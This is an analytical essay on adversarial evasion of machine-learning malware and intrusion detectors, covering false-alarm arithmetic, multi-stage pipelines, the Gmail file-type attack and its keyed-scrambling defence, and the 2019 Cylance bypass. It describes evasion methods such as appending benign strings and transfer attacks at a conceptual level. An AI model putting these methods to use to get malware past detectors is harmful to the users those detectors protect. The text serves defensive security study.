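Unlike a picture, malware can keep working after changes of any size, so no limit on edit distance is large enough to cover every attack. The limit can also be too broad. A remote-control program that connects to a company's help desk and a copy that connects to a criminal's server might differ by a dozen bytes, yet if either one is certified against edits of up to 137 bytes, the detector must give both the same label. For a 10-kilobyte file, a radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ altered files, most of which presumably would not run. The guarantee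 still holds when broken files are included, but the detector then has to withstand changes that no attacker would want. Huang and colleagues accept this because it is hard to specify which files still work.

Guarantees against short edits are still useful. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches from one set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so short edits could evade most of those rules. The attack on Gmail's file-type detector usually needed only 13 bytes. A certificate forces attackers to make larger changes, which may be slower to produce or easier for another check to notice.

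The guarantee for the monotonic detectors that Gimenez and colleagues analyse covers only certain kinds of change, but those changes can be any size. An edit-distance certificate covers every kind of change up to its radius.

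## What does operating a detector add to the problem?

Almost every file a deployed detector scans is harmless, and nobody has altered it to fool the detector. A defence against adversarial examples therefore has to be fast and accurate on ordinary files, or operators won't use it.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose a company scans a million files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are benign. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 9,990 false alarms a day and at most 1,000 true ones.

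| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine, if the detector catches all malware |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |

Even a small loss of accuracy can therefore make a defence unusable. Sequence squeezing raised the false-positive rate of Rosenberg and colleagues' detector only from 0.89% to 0.99%, but here that would add 999 false alarms a day, about as many as there are malicious files. In vision, the most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison was 5.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. A malware detector that wrongly flagged another 5.9% of benign files would add about 59,000 false alarms a day.

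Raising the threshold would bring false alarms back down, but the detector would miss more malware. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these misses, because a detector that never flags anything classifies 99.9% of these files correctly.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 contest that set operating limits for malware detectors. Each entry had to catch at least 90% of malware, flag at most 1% of benign files and respond within five seconds. The limit on false alarms was loose by the standards of the example above. The winning defence stopped 77% of the malware that the attackers submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding the malware inside other programs.

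### Time limits

A single machine that scans a million files a day has less than a tenth of a second for each. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, give typical times for three kinds of analysis. Matching a file against signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware, takes hundredths of a second. A model that examines the file without running it takes a fraction of a second, and running the file in a sandbox often takes several seconds.

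At a hundredth of a second per file, one machine finishes the day's million files in under three hours. At five seconds per file, the company needs 58 machines working around the clock. The unoptimised version of RS-Del, which takes a vote over many copies of a file, took about nine seconds for a 1-megabyte file. If every file were that size, the company would need about 104 machines. Adversarial training is also slow, but it happens before the detector is in use, so it doesn't slow down scanning. It has to be repeated, though, because drift means the detector needs regular retraining.

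### Several detectors in a row

Antivirus companies reduce the expense by running fast checks first. They keep the details secret, but Ponte and colleagues describe a typical design with three stages: signature matching, a model that examines the file, and a sandbox. The model clears files that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and sends only the rest to the sandbox.

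When a system combines several detectors, the attack success rate against one model can be much higher or lower than the rate against the whole system. Suppose an attacker can get 20% of malware past one detector and 30% past another. If either detector can block a file and their errors are independent, only 6% gets past both. Errors are often not independent, though, since a change that fools one model may fool a similar one. If the system instead accepts any file that the first detector clears, at least 20% gets through.

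Ponte and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind and found that filtering saved a lot of computing with only a marginal loss of detection. But the filtering also gave attackers more ways to evade the system. Training the later stages only on files that the earlier ones had passed on weakened robustness further, because it left those stages with less data. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often and slowed it down. These attacks targeted only the first two stages, because no effective tools existed for attacking the sandbox stage. The results therefore don't show how well the sandbox stage would resist an attack designed for it.

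An earlier pipeline, *SLIFER* (2024), stops as soon as one of its stages detects malware. It produced far fewer false alarms than the detectors it was compared with, but caught somewhat less malware.

### The Gmail study

An attacker can sometimes defeat a pipeline without fooling any of its malware detectors. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail uses its file-type model Magika and some other checks to choose a scanner. Fooling Magika can therefore keep malware away from the scanner most likely to catch it.

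Nasr and colleagues first assumed an attacker with full access to Magika's published parameters. They tested 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 file types. When the attacker could change any byte, five changes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. When the altered files also had to remain valid and keep working, the attack needed 13 changes.

Those success rates are for Magika alone. To test Gmail's whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues emailed a malicious PDF to their own account, with Google's permission, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed. They also had to get around Gmail's other file-type checks, and the method they used might stop some recipients' computers from opening the file. The test shows that the pipeline could fail, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

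For the defence, Nasr and colleagues assumed that Google would keep the parameters of its working model secret. An attacker could still use a transfer attack, developing the changes on substitute models trained on similar data. Retraining Magika from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but an attacker who trained many substitutes could regain most of that loss.

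Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika but abandoned it, partly because even a small drop in accuracy would affect millions of users. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

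Gmail now uses a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. The scrambling is one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, and the model is trained on scrambled bytes. Attackers without the key cannot predict how a change to the file will alter the model's input, so changes that fool the substitute models they train are less likely to fool the real one. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes still succeeded 20% of the time. More rounds would scramble the bytes more thoroughly but significantly reduce the model's accuracy. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

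Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind can increase the classifier's robustness "by 75%", even against an attacker who trains many substitutes. They don't define this figure or say which two results it compares. It measures the file-type model's resistance to transfer attacks, so it doesn't mean that Gmail catches 75% more malware. The 20% success rate at 50 bytes is more informative because it measures what the attacker could do.

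The defence is attack-agnostic by Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, since it needs no adversarial examples. But Nasr and colleagues designed it only for transfer attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker who has the key, or who can query the real system many times, could still defeat it. Changing many bytes at random can also fool the model. Nasr and colleagues aimed to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, a much easier goal than resisting every attack.

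### How Cylance's product failed in 2019

Pressure to avoid false alarms can create a weakness. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's neural-network antivirus product by adding text strings from a popular video game to it. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the product would otherwise have flagged them. The network then came to treat the game's strings as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

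The method worked on close to 90% of 384 malicious files, the researchers said, as quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance put the rate at 50% in its internal tests. It released a fix three days after the researchers published. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence. But the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) warned that the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade detection, and recommended using other kinds of detection alongside machine learning.

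A monotonic detector would have resisted this attack, because adding strings could not have lowered its score. But it also could not have used the game's strings to recognise the game as harmless. A safer way to prevent false alarms is to keep a list of exact fingerprints of known harmless files, which Ponte and colleagues describe as a common part of antivirus products. Malware containing a few of the game's strings would not match the game's fingerprint.

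### What real attackers do

Skylight's researchers found a shortcut by analysing the product, without needing to follow gradients. Criminals seem to use similarly simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In the study that NIST describes, they found 100 possible adversarial examples among phishing pages that a commercial detector was uncertain about. Of these, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. For decades, phishers have used tricks like these to confuse text-recognition software.

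This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, since it is hard to tell from a page how it was made. The sample also contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would have excluded very successful attacks, which make the detector confident that a page is harmless.

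Attackers may also have little reason to use advanced methods. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued in 2022 that building a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable traces takes more work than finding an adversarial change. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. This argument applies better to mass campaigns than to an attacker who alters one file for one victim, because Sophos might never see that file.

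If real attackers mostly guess, a defence trained only on gradient attacks may prepare a detector for the wrong changes. That strengthens the case for attack-agnostic defences, but it also means a defence can be useful even if it can't stop an attacker who knows everything about it.

### Watching for repeated queries

A defender can look for the repeated queries that many black-box attackers rely on, rather than for signs of alteration in each input. This doesn't require knowing which changes the attacker will make. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer system against spam, in which the first layer blocks automated activity, including rapid repeated queries. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer stopped them, which makes it harder to learn from the failure.

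Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, apply the idea to network intrusion detection and call their defence attack-agnostic. It monitors response times, processor use and traffic statistics. When response times or processor use shift suddenly, it looks for the traffic features that have moved furthest from normal and adds random noise to them before the detector sees them. The noise in feature i lies between −ε_i and ε_i, where

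$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\delta_i.$$

Here δ_i measures how far the feature has moved from normal, ε_base is the minimum noise, and α sets how strongly the defence reacts. For example, the detector might receive a packet size of 603 bytes instead of 600. The noise is supposed to mislead the attacker about how the detector makes decisions.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Malicious flows caught without defence | Malicious flows caught with defence |
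|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing (small changes, guided by indirect signals) | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search for the decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

With the defence, the detector caught fewer malicious flows in all three tests, although Ennaji and colleagues present its higher accuracy as an improvement in robustness. Only 143,849 of the 1,314,720 flows in the first two tests were malicious, so a detector that called every flow benign would be 89.06% accurate, the same accuracy they report for silent probing with the defence. The transfer attack had mainly caused false alarms, and the defence reduced these from 83% to about 36% of benign flows, but it also made the detector miss more than half of the malicious ones. If noise makes the detector miss attacks, an attacker might trigger the defence on purpose.

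Better query monitoring would still miss attackers who make few queries. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, which takes at least 70 queries, one for each page and detector. The winners used only 320, relying on their knowledge of how web pages work, while another successful team used 9,982. A query limit that stopped that team might not have stopped the winners. A limit may still slow attackers down. One team that used 608 queries finished in 12 days, while the winners, who were trying to use as few as possible, took 42 days.

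Some attackers make no queries at all. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple changes made without knowledge of the model or access to its output. Other attackers can do all their testing on their own copy of the detector, as they could with Magika and Cylance's product, so the operator sees only the finished attack.
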